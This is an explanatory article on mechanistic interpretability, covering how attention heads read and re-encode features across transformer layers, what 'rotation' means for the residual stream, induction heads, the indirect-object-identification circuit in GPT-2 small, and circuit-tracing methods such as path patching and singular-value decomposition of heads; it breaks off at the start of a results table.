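# How attention heads carry and re-encode features across transformer layers, and how circuit tracing follows them

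## How attention heads move information, and what rotation means here

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer that computation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes this as turning a network's learned parameters into algorithms that people can read. Part of the computation moves information between positions in the text, because the model makes its prediction at the last position but the prediction often depends on much earlier words.

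Suppose a text contains the word "Digital" and ends where an acronym should begin. At the position of "Digital", part of the model's vector marks the word as "Digital". At the final position, the model has a different vector, part of which raises the score of the letter "D". How does a feature of an input word become a feature that promotes an output?

Attention heads move information, and they usually write it in a different direction from the one they read it from. People often describe this as features "rotating" through the layers. The word covers several different things, only some of which are rotations in the mathematical sense of linear maps that preserve all lengths and angles.

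### The stream and what it holds

The model keeps one vector for each token. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a learned table, and each layer adds its output to the vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) compares it to a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all layers exchange information through it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

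Attention heads bring in information from other positions, while MLP layers work on each position separately. An MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's width. Modern models also normalize the vector before each attention and MLP layer (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts each coordinate by learned amounts. RMSNorm, used in Llama 2 and other recent models, does not subtract the mean and divides by the root mean square instead.

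After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Each row of W_U is a direction in the stream. The logit of "D" is the dot product of the final vector with the row for "D", so adding to the stream along that row makes "D" more likely.

In this literature, a feature is a unit that is active on few inputs, has a direction in the stream, and ideally stands for one concept. An input feature responds to particular tokens in the prompt ("this word is Digital"), and an output feature promotes particular next tokens ("say D"). There are many more concepts than dimensions. According to the leading hypothesis, superposition, models handle this by storing features along directions that overlap a little.

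The geometry allows it, because a 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions but far more nearly perpendicular ones. If two feature directions have a cosine of 0.1, a feature of strength 5 along one shows up as 0.5 along the other, which is tolerable noise as long as few features are active at once. The extra directions are needed because an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, 100 times as many neurons as dimensions have already had to share the stream.

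As a result, a single neuron or coordinate tends to respond to a mixture of unrelated things, so researchers train auxiliary networks to recover the features. These include sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features, and transcoders, which replace an MLP.

### One head, two circuits

Textbooks describe an attention layer by stacking the results of all its heads and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into blocks, one for each head, and showed that the layer is exactly a sum of heads that work independently. The output of a single head at position t is

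head(t) = Σ A(t,s) · W_O W_V x_s, summed over all positions s up to t.

Here x_s is the (normalized) vector at the source position s. The value matrix W_V reduces it from the width of the stream to the width of the head, often 64 or 128 numbers, and the output matrix W_O expands the result to the width of the stream again. The attention weight A(t,s) is a number between 0 and 1, and for each t the weights sum to 1.

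The weights come from two further matrices. The query matrix W_Q acts on the vector at t, the key matrix W_K acts on the vector at s, and the dot product of the two results gives a score:

score(t,s) = (W_Q x_t) · (W_K x_s) / √(width of the head).

A softmax over all available source positions turns the scores into attention weights. W_Q and W_K together form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. W_V and W_O form the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies and in which direction it writes the copy. The QK circuit can make the copy larger or smaller, but once the attention weights are fixed, only the OV circuit affects what each source position contributes.

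This division shows up in a class of mistakes. In models with a single attention layer, a head may raise the score of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The OV circuit determines what attending to "keep" promotes, whichever later word attends to it, so the same head must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors. They also used the division by running a model once to record its attention weights, then again with those weights frozen. In a model that has only attention layers, and leaving normalization aside, the logits of the frozen run are a linear function of the input tokens, so it is possible to calculate exactly what each path contributed, though the frozen run doesn't show why a head attended where it did.

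Even a head that simply repeats a word usually has to change the vector it carries. The direct path from embedding to unembedding, which skips every layer, tends to represent which word follows which, so the embedding of "Barack" should raise the model's score for "Obama", not "Barack". A head that predicts a second "Barack" from the first therefore has to read the direction that means "this token is Barack" and write the direction that means "say Barack". Elhage and colleagues analysed the embedding and unembedding matrices together and found some dimensions that both use and others that only one uses.

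To detect heads of this kind, they multiplied out the whole path, W_U W_O W_V W_E, where W_E is the embedding matrix. The product gives how much attending to each token raises the logit of every token. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits, and by this measure 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying. They caution that this isn't proof, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some attended tokens. Other heads change the content as well as the direction. If the tokenizer has split "Ralph" into "R" and "alph", some heads attend from the "R" to an earlier, unsplit " Ralph" and promote "alph".

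### A head in four dimensions

A small example shows what a head does to a vector. The stream has four perpendicular axes of length one, e₁ to e₄, and the head has width one. The head's value matrix picks out the coordinate along e₁, and its output matrix writes along e₃. The vector at the source position is 2e₁ + e₂, where e₁ means "this word is Digital" and e₂ means "this word has a capital letter". The head attends to this position with weight 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 goes to positions whose vectors have no component along e₁.

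1. The value matrix reads the source vector and returns 2.
2. The output matrix turns this number into the vector 2e₃.
3. The attention weight scales it to 1.6e₃, and the model adds that to the stream at the destination.

If the destination held e₄ before, it now holds 1.6e₃ + e₄. The source still holds 2e₁ + e₂. Suppose e₃ is the direction that the unembedding reads for the letter "D". Then the logit of "D" has gone up by 1.6 (ignoring the final normalization), and an input feature at one position has become an output feature at another. The destination has no component along e₁, the direction for "Digital", so a later head has to read the copied information along e₃.

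The head has copied the e₁ part of the source vector, re-encoded it along e₃, and dropped the e₂ part. This is not a rotation, because a rotation preserves lengths and angles and can be undone. The source vector has length √5, about 2.24, and the copy has length 1.6. The vectors e₁ and e₁ + e₂ lie 45 degrees apart, but the head sends both to multiples of e₃, with no angle between them. The copying can't be undone either, because nobody could tell from 1.6e₃ whether the source had a capital letter.

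Real heads are not rotations for the same reason, on a larger scale. The matrix W_O W_V maps the stream to itself, but it passes through the head's narrower width, so its rank (the number of independent directions that can come out) is at most that width. The models of Elhage and colleagues typically had 12 heads of width 64 in each layer and a stream of 12 × 64 = 768 dimensions. In such a model, one head sends at least 704 independent directions to zero, while a rotation sends none to zero. A head might preserve angles within the 64 or fewer directions it does read, if it stretched them all by the same factor, but this has to be measured for each head. Even a head that did so would rotate only a small subspace of the stream.

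### Four things called rotation

Writers on transformers use "rotation" in four senses, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. It can mean the choice of coordinates used to describe the whole network, the movement of all representations from one layer to the next, a change in the direction of a single concept, or the map from a head's input direction to its output direction, like the step from e₁ to e₃ above.

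#### The choice of coordinates

Elhage and colleagues say that the residual stream has no "privileged basis", meaning that rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior exactly the same. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) state this as a theorem in *SliceGPT*, and Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026) give a short proof in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*. The proof goes roughly as follows.

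Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, which means that QᵀQ is the identity. (Q may include a reflection, which also preserves lengths and angles, and this literature mostly calls both rotations.) Suppose we replace every vector x in the stream with Qx. We multiply each matrix W that reads from the stream by Qᵀ on the right, so that it computes WQᵀQx = Wx. The queries, keys, values and neuron inputs are then unchanged, and so are the outputs of the nonlinear steps. We multiply each matrix that writes to the stream by Q on the left, so that a layer that added the vector Δ now adds QΔ. The sum is Qx + QΔ = Q(x + Δ), which is the old stream in new coordinates. If we do the same to the embedding, which writes to the stream, and to the unembedding, which reads from it, the logits are identical.

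Without normalization, any invertible matrix could replace Q, since its inverse would cancel it at the next reading matrix. Normalization narrows the choice to orthogonal matrices, as *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) sets out, because dividing a vector by its length gives the same result before or after a rotation, but not before or after a general stretch. RMSNorm's learned rescaling acts on each coordinate separately, which would break the symmetry, but *QuaRot* (2024) notes that one can absorb it into the neighbouring weights first. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which singles out the direction with all coordinates equal, and an arbitrary rotation would move that direction. Ashkboos and colleagues get around this by building the subtraction into the embedding and the writing matrices, so that the vectors arrive with a mean of zero and only the RMSNorm part remains.

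In the four-dimensional example, the theorem means that "the head writes along e₃" depends partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. If we swap e₁ and e₃ throughout the network, the same head reads along e₃ and writes along e₁. The swap preserves the right angle between the head's reading and writing directions, the strength of the copy, and the rank and eigenvalues of the matrix. This freedom does not extend to MLP neurons. An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so mixing the neurons by a rotation would change what the layer computes, as Ferrando and colleagues explain.

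Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, link this symmetry to a training method that takes its steps in rotated coordinates. Ashkboos and colleagues use it for compression. They rotate the stream so that the directions carrying little variance line up with coordinates, then delete those coordinates. They removed up to 25% of the parameters of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and kept 99% of its performance on their test tasks.

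Ashkboos and colleagues wanted a different rotation for each block of the network, but the theorem allows only one rotation for the whole network. This is because the skip connection carries the old vector past each layer and adds it to the layer's output. If the stream uses different coordinates before and after a layer, the old content arrives in the wrong coordinates, so they had to insert an extra matrix into every skip connection to convert it. An ordinary transformer has no such matrix, so whatever a layer writes stays in the stream as written until a later layer writes something that cancels it.

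A layer could still rotate existing content, but doing so would use some of its heads' width. Suppose a head attends only to its own position, with weight 1. Ignoring normalization, the stream changes from x to x + W_O W_V x, which equals Rx for a rotation R if W_O W_V equals R minus the identity. To turn e₁ into e₃, the head must write e₃ − e₁, which adds the new copy and cancels the old one. A rotation within one plane uses only two dimensions of the head's width. Rotating all 768 dimensions this way would take the full width of all 12 heads in the layer, leaving none to bring in information from other positions.

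Partial erasure of this sort may well happen. Elhage and colleagues report hints of heads that attend mainly to the current token and have large negative eigenvalues, as one would expect of heads that remove old content from the residual stream.

#### Movement of the whole stream

Here the coordinate system stays fixed while the vectors change. Researchers collect the vectors of many tokens at one layer and of the same tokens at the next, then look for a single map from the first set to the second. They test whether that map is close to a rotation by fitting the best rotation and measuring what it fails to explain.

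Ashkboos and colleagues needed a separate rotation for each block because the signals at different blocks "were not aligned". They compared principal components, the axes along which the vectors vary most. If a layer adds a lot of new content in new directions, those axes turn even though the content already in the stream does not change. Their finding is therefore weak evidence that the stream itself rotates, though it does show that the important directions differ between depths.

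#### The direction of a single concept

A researcher can also follow one concept by averaging the vectors for texts that involve it, or training a classifier for it, separately at each layer and comparing the resulting directions. These directions can differ without any rotation too. Suppose a position holds 2e₁ and a later layer adds a second copy of the same concept, 2e₃, at that position. The average vector for the concept is now 2e₁ + 2e₃, which is 45 degrees from the original. The component along e₁ is still 2, and the length has grown from 2 to about 2.83.

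Normalization can hide the growth. It scales both vectors to the same length before the next layer reads them, so the new vector looks as if it has only rotated by 45 degrees. A unit that reads along e₁ still detects the concept, but at about 0.7 times the original strength. An angle between layers therefore doesn't show whether the model moved the old representation or added to it. Distinguishing the two requires checking whether the old direction still carries the information.

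The direction that represents a concept also depends on position. In the example with "Digital", the concept lies along e₁ at the source and along e₃ at the destination, at the same depth. A measurement that pools the two positions would return a direction between e₁ and e₃.

#### The map of a single head

A head's weights determine how it re-encodes a feature. The matrix W_O W_V maps an input direction to an output direction, and the attention weight only changes the size of the output. When a second head reads what the first wrote, multiplying their matrices gives the combined mapping. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. A concept may change direction at each hop, but each copy left behind keeps its direction. In this sense attention does change how a model encodes a concept, but this is also where the term "rotation" is least accurate, for the reasons of rank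 and length given above.

### Reading a middle layer with the unembedding

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, applies the unembedding to a middle layer's residual vector as if it came from the last layer. In GPT-2, the resulting predictions converge gradually on the final one and almost never look like the input token. But *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens failed to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that "representational drift" between layers makes its output hard to interpret even where it seems to work.

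As nostalgebraist points out, a model could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes but rotate its vectors arbitrarily at every layer, and the lens would then show gibberish. nostalgebraist gives two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. The skip connection makes "no change" the easiest thing for a layer to learn, and training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Both reasons are plausible, but they concern what training tends to favour, so they don't settle whether a particular model rotates its vectors.

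The lens can also give a blank reading when there is no rotation. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text in which the phrase "when people say plasma" occurs twice and looked at the prediction for the second "plasma". The model predicted the word correctly, but it became the top prediction only in the very last layers. At the position of the first "plasma", the lens ranked the word unusually high for an input token through much of the network. A head that reads the word at its old position and writes "say plasma" at the new one only near the end of the network would produce this pattern.

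## Copying a name: circuits made of attention heads

To predict the second "plasma" in that text, a head at the last word, "say", has to attend to the first "plasma". It can't do this by matching identical words, because the last position doesn't hold "plasma" yet. It can use the fact that the first "plasma" also followed a "say", but those two words are at neighbouring positions, and a head only compares the vector at one position with the vector at another. An earlier head therefore has to combine information about that "say" and "plasma" in one vector.

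### Induction in two layers

Elhage and colleagues found such a pair of heads in a two-layer model without MLPs, and named the second one an induction head. Suppose a text contains the tokens A and B in a row and later ends on another A, so that B is a good guess for what comes next. Write a and b for the embeddings of A and B. Write OV₁ and OV₂ for the matrices W_O W_V of the earlier and the later head, and QK₂ for the later head's W_QᵀW_K, which turns a pair of vectors into an attention score. Leaving out normalization and constant factors, the circuit works like this:

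1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from B to the A before it and adds OV₁a to the stream at B. The stream there now holds b + OV₁a, where b means "this token is B" and OV₁a means "preceded by A".
2. In the second layer, the induction head forms its query from a, at the second A. Its score for the position of B is aᵀ QK₂ (b + OV₁a), which is aᵀ QK₂ b plus aᵀ QK₂ OV₁ a. The second term is large, so the head attends to B.
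3. The head reads b there and adds OV₂b to the stream at the second A, which raises the logit of B.

The circuit depends on step 1 writing the information about A in a new direction. If the previous-token head wrote a itself, the position of B would hold the direction for "this token is A", and a later head could not distinguish a token that is A from one that follows A.

When the current token has not occurred before, induction heads attend to the first token of the text and do nothing. To test this account, Elhage and colleagues used a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so that knowing which words usually go together could not help. The heads still attended to the token after the current token's previous occurrence. The same pattern can complete a name, as when a prompt for Claude 3.5 Haiku mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt".

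The induction head's attention pattern shows that the second A attends to B, but it doesn't show the previous-token head that the induction head relies on to find B. Elhage and colleagues point out that gradients can miss the earlier head too. Once the induction head puts nearly all its attention on B, a small change in the key hardly changes the softmax, so gradients attribute almost nothing to the token before B.

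### Query, key and value composition

A later head has three matrices that read from the stream, so an earlier head can affect it in three ways.

- **Query composition** (QK₂ᵀ OV₁): the later head's query reads what the earlier head wrote. This changes where the later head attends from that position.
- **Key composition** (QK₂ OV₁): the later head's key reads it. This changes which positions attract the later head's attention, as in induction.
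- **Value composition** (OV₂ OV₁): the later head's value matrix reads it, and the head carries the information one hop further. This gives the virtual attention heads of the previous section.

Elhage and colleagues measured how strongly two heads compose by taking two matrices, one from each head, and dividing the size of their product by the product of their sizes. For key composition, the score is ‖QK₂ OV₁‖ / (‖QK₂‖ ‖OV₁‖), where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score is high if the earlier head writes mostly along directions that the later head reads. The researchers subtracted the score that random matrices of the same shape would get.

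In their two-layer model, only key composition with a single first-layer head seemed to matter. They later found a bug in the code behind that diagram. In the corrected version, the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. This fits other two-layer models, where some induction heads seem to match more than one preceding token.

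Value composition mattered little. With the attention weights frozen, removing every path that runs through two heads' OV matrices in a row barely changed the model's loss. The researchers suspected that larger models would use value composition more, and at least one circuit in GPT-2 uses it.

### What the eigenvalues show

An induction head has to match a token with itself twice, once when attending and once when copying. The matrix W_Eᵀ QK₂ OV₁ W_E gives the attention score for every pair of a current token and a token that precedes the source position. The matrix W_U OV₂ W_E describes the copying, following the full path from tokens to logits as in the one-layer model. Both matrices need large positive numbers on the diagonal, where the two tokens are the same.

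The sum of a matrix's eigenvalues equals the sum of its diagonal, so mostly positive eigenvalues mean that, on average, tokens match or promote themselves. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. For all the induction heads in the model, both matrices had strongly positive eigenvalues. Elhage and colleagues had picked out these heads because the key-composition product was large, but that did not guarantee this result, since a large product could just as well have had negative eigenvalues.

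Positive eigenvalues mean that attending to a token raises that token's own logit on average, but not necessarily for every token. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, the matrix with rows (3, 2) and (−1, −0.5) has eigenvalues of about 2.28 and 0.22. Both are positive, yet attending to the second token lowers that token's own logit by 0.5.

Positive eigenvalues also don't mean that the head keeps a word in the same direction. Suppose a word's embedding lies along e₁ and the unembedding reads the word along e₃. A head that reads e₁ and writes e₃ copies the word perfectly, and the matrix from tokens to logits has a positive eigenvalue. But the head's own matrix, which maps the stream to itself, has only zero eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of the full path test whether the right token comes out, even if its direction changes along the way.

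### Mary and John in GPT-2 small

Induction copies the token that followed the current one earlier in the text. Other tasks need a head to choose between two candidates. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied the best-known example, indirect-object identification, in which a model continues a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the right answer is "Mary". The model was GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Across 100,000 sentences made from 15 templates, it ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average.

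The circuit they described has 26 heads, and its core does the following.

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal about where it stood. Two induction heads do the same job by a longer route. They attend to the token after the first "John", which previous-token heads have marked as following "John".
2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John", read this signal and write it into the stream at "to".
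3. Also at "to", name-mover heads form their queries from a stream that now contains the signal. As a result they attend to "Mary" more than to either "John", and they copy the name they attend to.

All three kinds of composition occur here. The S-inhibition heads read the duplicate signal through their values, the name movers read the S-inhibition signal through their queries, and the induction heads use keys as before. Attention copies "Mary" itself only once, at the last step. The other heads carry information about "John".

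To check that name movers copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the stream at a name after the first MLP layer and multiplied it by the head's OV matrix and the unembedding. This gives the logits the head would produce if it attended only to that name. The name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, the negative name movers, also attend to names but write in the opposite direction, which lowers the names' logits.

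#### Path patching

A head's output can influence every later component, so switching the head off doesn't reveal which of them used it. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to test one connection at a time. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, in which no name repeats. Then they ran the original again, but gave one later component the head's output from the altered sentence. The replacement could travel through the residual stream and the MLPs, but not through other heads. Everything after the receiving component ran as usual. If the connection matters, the gap between the two names' logits shrinks.

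Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. With the logits as the receiver, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, called the name movers, had the largest positive effect (the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero). With the name movers' queries as the receiver, heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 stood out. Patching all four at once shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" to the first "John".

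Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads write both the name to avoid and its position, and that the position signal is stronger. They traced the position signal to the duplicate-token and induction heads by patching in those heads' outputs from sentences where the names were in a different order. This reduced the logit gap by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads directly. Patching in outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same positions had less than 8% of the effect of direct patching. The duplicate-token and induction heads therefore mostly pass on the position of "John" rather than the name itself.

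The account has gaps. When the researchers knocked out all three name movers, the logit gap fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Run alone, with every other head replaced by its average output, the circuit reproduced 87% of the model's logit gap. But a search for bad cases found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, by as much as 3.09 in logit gap. The circuit also leaves the MLPs untouched, and the model can't do the task when all the MLPs after the first are removed.

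One prediction did work. If the model relies on detecting duplicates, adding a sentence that repeats "Mary" should cause more errors. With that sentence added, the share of cases in which the model ranked the wrong name above the right one rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding a sentence that repeats "John" instead lowered the share to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

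### The directions that carry the signal

Path patching shows that head 8.6 influences head 9.9, but not which direction in the stream carries the influence. Each head in GPT-2 small can write along 64 independent directions. To separate them, later researchers used the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

OV = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + s₆₄u₆₄v₆₄ᵀ.

Each piece reads the stream's component along one direction v, multiplies it by a number s (the singular value), and writes the result along another direction u. The v's are perpendicular to each other, and so are the u's. The head in the four-dimensional example has a single piece, with v = e₁ and u = e₃.

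Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, first tried the composition score on whole heads in GPT-2 small, but pairs known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. They then scored each piece separately, and a few stood out. One of head 8.6's 64 pieces composed with name mover 9.9 far more strongly than the others, scoring five standard deviations above the average. The other S-inhibition heads each had one dominant piece too, and duplicate-token head 3.0 communicated with them mainly through two pieces.

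They then edited the weights and measured the name mover's attention to the right name minus its attention to the first mention of the wrong one. Deleting the top-scoring piece from a single S-inhibition head reduced this difference by 7 to 14%, except in head 7.3, where deletion had little effect. Keeping only that piece in each S-inhibition head reduced the difference from about 0.7 to 0.3. Keeping only the piece with the largest singular value reduced it to 0.04, so a particular later head may not use the direction along which an earlier head writes most strongly.

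Merullo and colleagues also tested what one of these directions encodes by replacing the entire output of head 8.10 with a multiple of its key direction, so that no information from the names themselves could pass through the head. Negative multiples drew the name mover's attention away from the first name in the sentence, and positive multiples drew it away from the second, whether or not that name was the right answer. The direction therefore encodes "first" or "second", which agrees with the position signal of Wang and colleagues.

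Such interventions can mislead, because a patch along some direction may activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. To address this, Merullo and colleagues swapped the signals between pairs of minimally different sentences. The swap removed 97.5% of the logit gap and made the model prefer the other name in 35% of cases. A direction that earlier researchers had optimized for this purpose reached 111.5% and 45.1%. Merullo and colleagues read their direction from the weights alone, and it came fairly close to those results. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction, but it doesn't rule out that the patch activates a pathway the model normally leaves unused.

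Merullo and colleagues also tried prompts with longer lists, which named several objects to buy and then repeated all but one in a different order. The model had to supply the missing object. In the space defined by three of these directions, different regions made the name mover attend to different places in the list. They raised accuracy on lists of three objects from 64% to 86% by setting the signal to the region for the right answer, which required knowing the answer's place in the list. At around nine or ten objects, the regions became small and broke up, and they think this crowding partly explains why the model fails on long lists.

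The search's one notable failure was key composition between a previous-token head and an induction head, where no piece stood out. A plausible reason is that one direction is enough to encode "first or second", while an induction head has to match any token in the vocabulary and needs many directions to tell tokens apart.

#### Why a head attended where it did

The scores in *Talking Heads* come from the weights and don't depend on the text. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, asked which pieces a head uses on a particular pair of tokens. They decomposed the QK matrix, where each piece k pairs a direction u_k at the destination with a direction v_k at the source. The attention score becomes a sum of 64 terms,

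score(t,s) = Σ σ_k (u_k · x_t)(v_k · x_s),

where σ_k is the singular value, and they extended the vectors by one coordinate to take in the bias terms. They discarded the largest set of terms whose sum was zero or less and treated the rest as the signal. Typically 20 terms or fewer remained, often just two or three. The number was also small on ordinary text unrelated to the task.

Previous-token head 4.11 used mainly one term, while S-inhibition head 8.6 consistently used about six. Duplicate-token head 3.0 used a broad set because, Franco and Crovella explain, it has to compare whole token identities. This supports the same explanation for the missing induction signal.

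To trace a circuit, they projected the output of every earlier head onto the directions in use and added up the results, weighting each by √σ_k. The sum estimates how much that head contributed to the later head's attention. They kept the smallest set of heads that accounted for 70% of the total and repeated the step for each of them. They started from the three name movers and covered 256 prompts. Of the heads in the most frequent connections, 52% belonged to the 2022 circuit of Wang and colleagues, and the trace recovered 69% of the heads in that circuit. Since the 2022 circuit is incomplete, some of the extra heads may belong in it. For example, head 2.8 attends to the verb ("gave") and feeds two heads that are in the circuit.

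They tested connections by removing or doubling the signal. Removing it almost always hurt the model's performance on the task, and doubling it generally improved performance. Both edits barely changed the stream's vector, which usually had a cosine similarity above 0.999 with the original, so directions that hold a tiny share of the vector's length can still control where a later head attends.

*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) replaced the rule of thumb with an explicit definition. For a given act of attention, Franco and Crovella look for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the attention would not have happened if those components had not written to that subspace. Because attention is relative, they measure how much a head prefers one token over the average of the others. Their method finds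 the circuit for one prompt from a single run of the model, and they report a surprising degree of coordination across heads. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) introduced a refined version, ACC++, which includes embeddings and MLPs as possible senders. The signals it finds can often be described briefly in plain language.

### Two heads can be enough

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) tests whether the task needs such a long chain of heads by training tiny models on that task alone. Each input had a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them, and an end marker. The model then had to give the name that appeared only once. There were six possible names, and the residual stream had eight dimensions.

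A single head failed the task, attending about equally to both names and giving each a probability of about one half. Two heads in the same layer solved it perfectly. The first wrote roughly the sum of the two names' directions and the second wrote roughly the right name's direction minus the wrong one's, so the wrong name cancels when the model adds their outputs.

The second head attended more to the name that did not repeat, which seems odd in a one-layer model. The query at the closing marker is always the same, and each name's score depends only on that name and its position, so no score can reflect a repetition. The effect must come from the softmax, which keeps the total attention fixed, so the third name's score can reduce the attention on the other two.

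Adhikari also computed eigenvalues for the path from tokens to logits. The first head's eigenvalues are consistent with plain copying. Half of the second head's were real and positive, and the other half were complex with negative real parts. Adhikari describes this as rotation because a pair of complex eigenvalues corresponds to a turn within a plane, usually with some stretching and skew. This turn is among mixtures of tokens, so it doesn't show that the head rotates the residual stream.

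In a second model, which had two layers with one head each, Adhikari removed the first head's output in turn from the second head's queries, values and keys. Accuracy fell by about 100% for the queries, 93% for the values and 27% for the keys. The paper's abstract attributes the composition mainly to interactions between queries and keys, but by these numbers the values mattered nearly as much as the queries, and the keys mattered much less. In the two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues, the keys were what mattered, so the kind of composition depends on the task.

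Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complex than a task requires because the same heads have to serve many tasks. That may be right, but the comparison with GPT-2 is uneven. The names were always in the same positions, and every training batch contained all 60 possible inputs, so the perfect score doesn't show that the two heads could handle a new name or a longer sentence.

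### Heads with several jobs

The labels for heads in these circuits come from narrow sets of prompts. On ordinary web text, Merullo and colleagues found the S-inhibition heads active in lists, such as lists of chemicals, where they attend from a comma to the items before it and there is no subject to inhibit. The induction heads in GPT-2 small can raise the logit of the next token in a repeated sequence, as their name suggests, but in the sentences about Mary and John their output serves as a pointer. Nam et al. (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, found more generally that a head's role depends on its interactions with other heads, and that a model can contain several small circuits, each sufficient for the same task.

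Even a correct label for a head doesn't specify what information the head moved. A name mover that attends to "Mary" can carry up to 64 independent numbers to the final position. Some of these raise the logit of "Mary", and others might mark the word as a name or encode its position in the sentence.

Splitting the head into smaller parts helps, but a description of one part alone can still predict effects that don't occur. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a component of a query matrix that is strongly active on forms of "to be". In some texts the component has no causal effect on these words, because it changes the attention only if a matching key component is active at an earlier position.

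The decomposition forces singular directions to be perpendicular and allows at most 64 per head, while features in superposition overlap and can be far more numerous. A feature may therefore spread over several singular directions, and several features may share one. To identify what a head moved, researchers need a separately trained dictionary of features. Attribution graphs use features from such dictionaries as their nodes.

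## Does the whole residual stream rotate between layers?

A dictionary gives each feature a direction in the stream, and researchers often train it on vectors from a single layer. If the next layer rotated the whole stream, every direction in the dictionary would be wrong at that layer, but one rotation would correct them all. If layers mostly add content, the old directions would still work, and the directions of the added features could not be found by rotating the old ones.

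Nearly all measurements of rotation between layers come from 2026 preprints that have not been peer reviewed. The most detailed measurements used small models, with about 125 million parameters or fewer.

### Fitting a rotation

The usual method is orthogonal Procrustes analysis. Researchers write the vectors of many tokens at one layer as the rows of a matrix X, and the vectors of the same tokens at a later layer as the rows of Y. They subtract the mean from each set and look for the orthogonal matrix R that makes ‖XR − Y‖² as small as possible, where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. Multiplied out, this is

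‖XR − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on R, because a rotation does not change the length of X. The singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ gives the solution directly: the best rotation is R = UVᵀ.

The fit always returns a rotation, even when the layer did something else. Suppose the stream has two dimensions and four tokens sit at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A layer reads each token's first coordinate and adds a copy of it to the second. The tokens move to (1, 1), (−1, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1). In two dimensions the angle θ of the best rotation is given by

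tan θ = Σ(x₁y₂ − x₂y₁) / Σ(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂) = 2/4,

so θ is about 26.6 degrees. Without any rotation, the squared distances between the old and new positions add up to 2. After the rotation they add up to 1.06.

The squared lengths of the new vectors add up to 6, so the rotated old positions account for 1 − 1.06/6 = 82% of the new arrangement. The unrotated positions already account for 67%. The rotation explains only 47% of the change (1 − 1.06/2). The vectors have also grown by a factor of 1.22 on average, and a rotation can't change a vector's length.

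This layer applies a shear, not a rotation. A shear slides points parallel to one axis by an amount that depends on another coordinate. Every token keeps its first coordinate, so a later head that reads along the first axis would get the same value as before.

### A shared turn and mostly new content

In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) applied this method to nine models trained from scratch on web text. All had the design of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers, a 768-dimensional stream and 125 million parameters, and differed only in random seed. Four failed to become usable, so the results come from the other five.

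For each pair of neighbouring layers, Oskin fitted a rotation to about 250,000 token vectors, then applied it to concept directions not used in the fit. A separate measurement covered the token vectors over the last few layers, where the model's prediction appears.

| Result | What it measures | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| 29° | How far the concept directions turn | One layer to the next |
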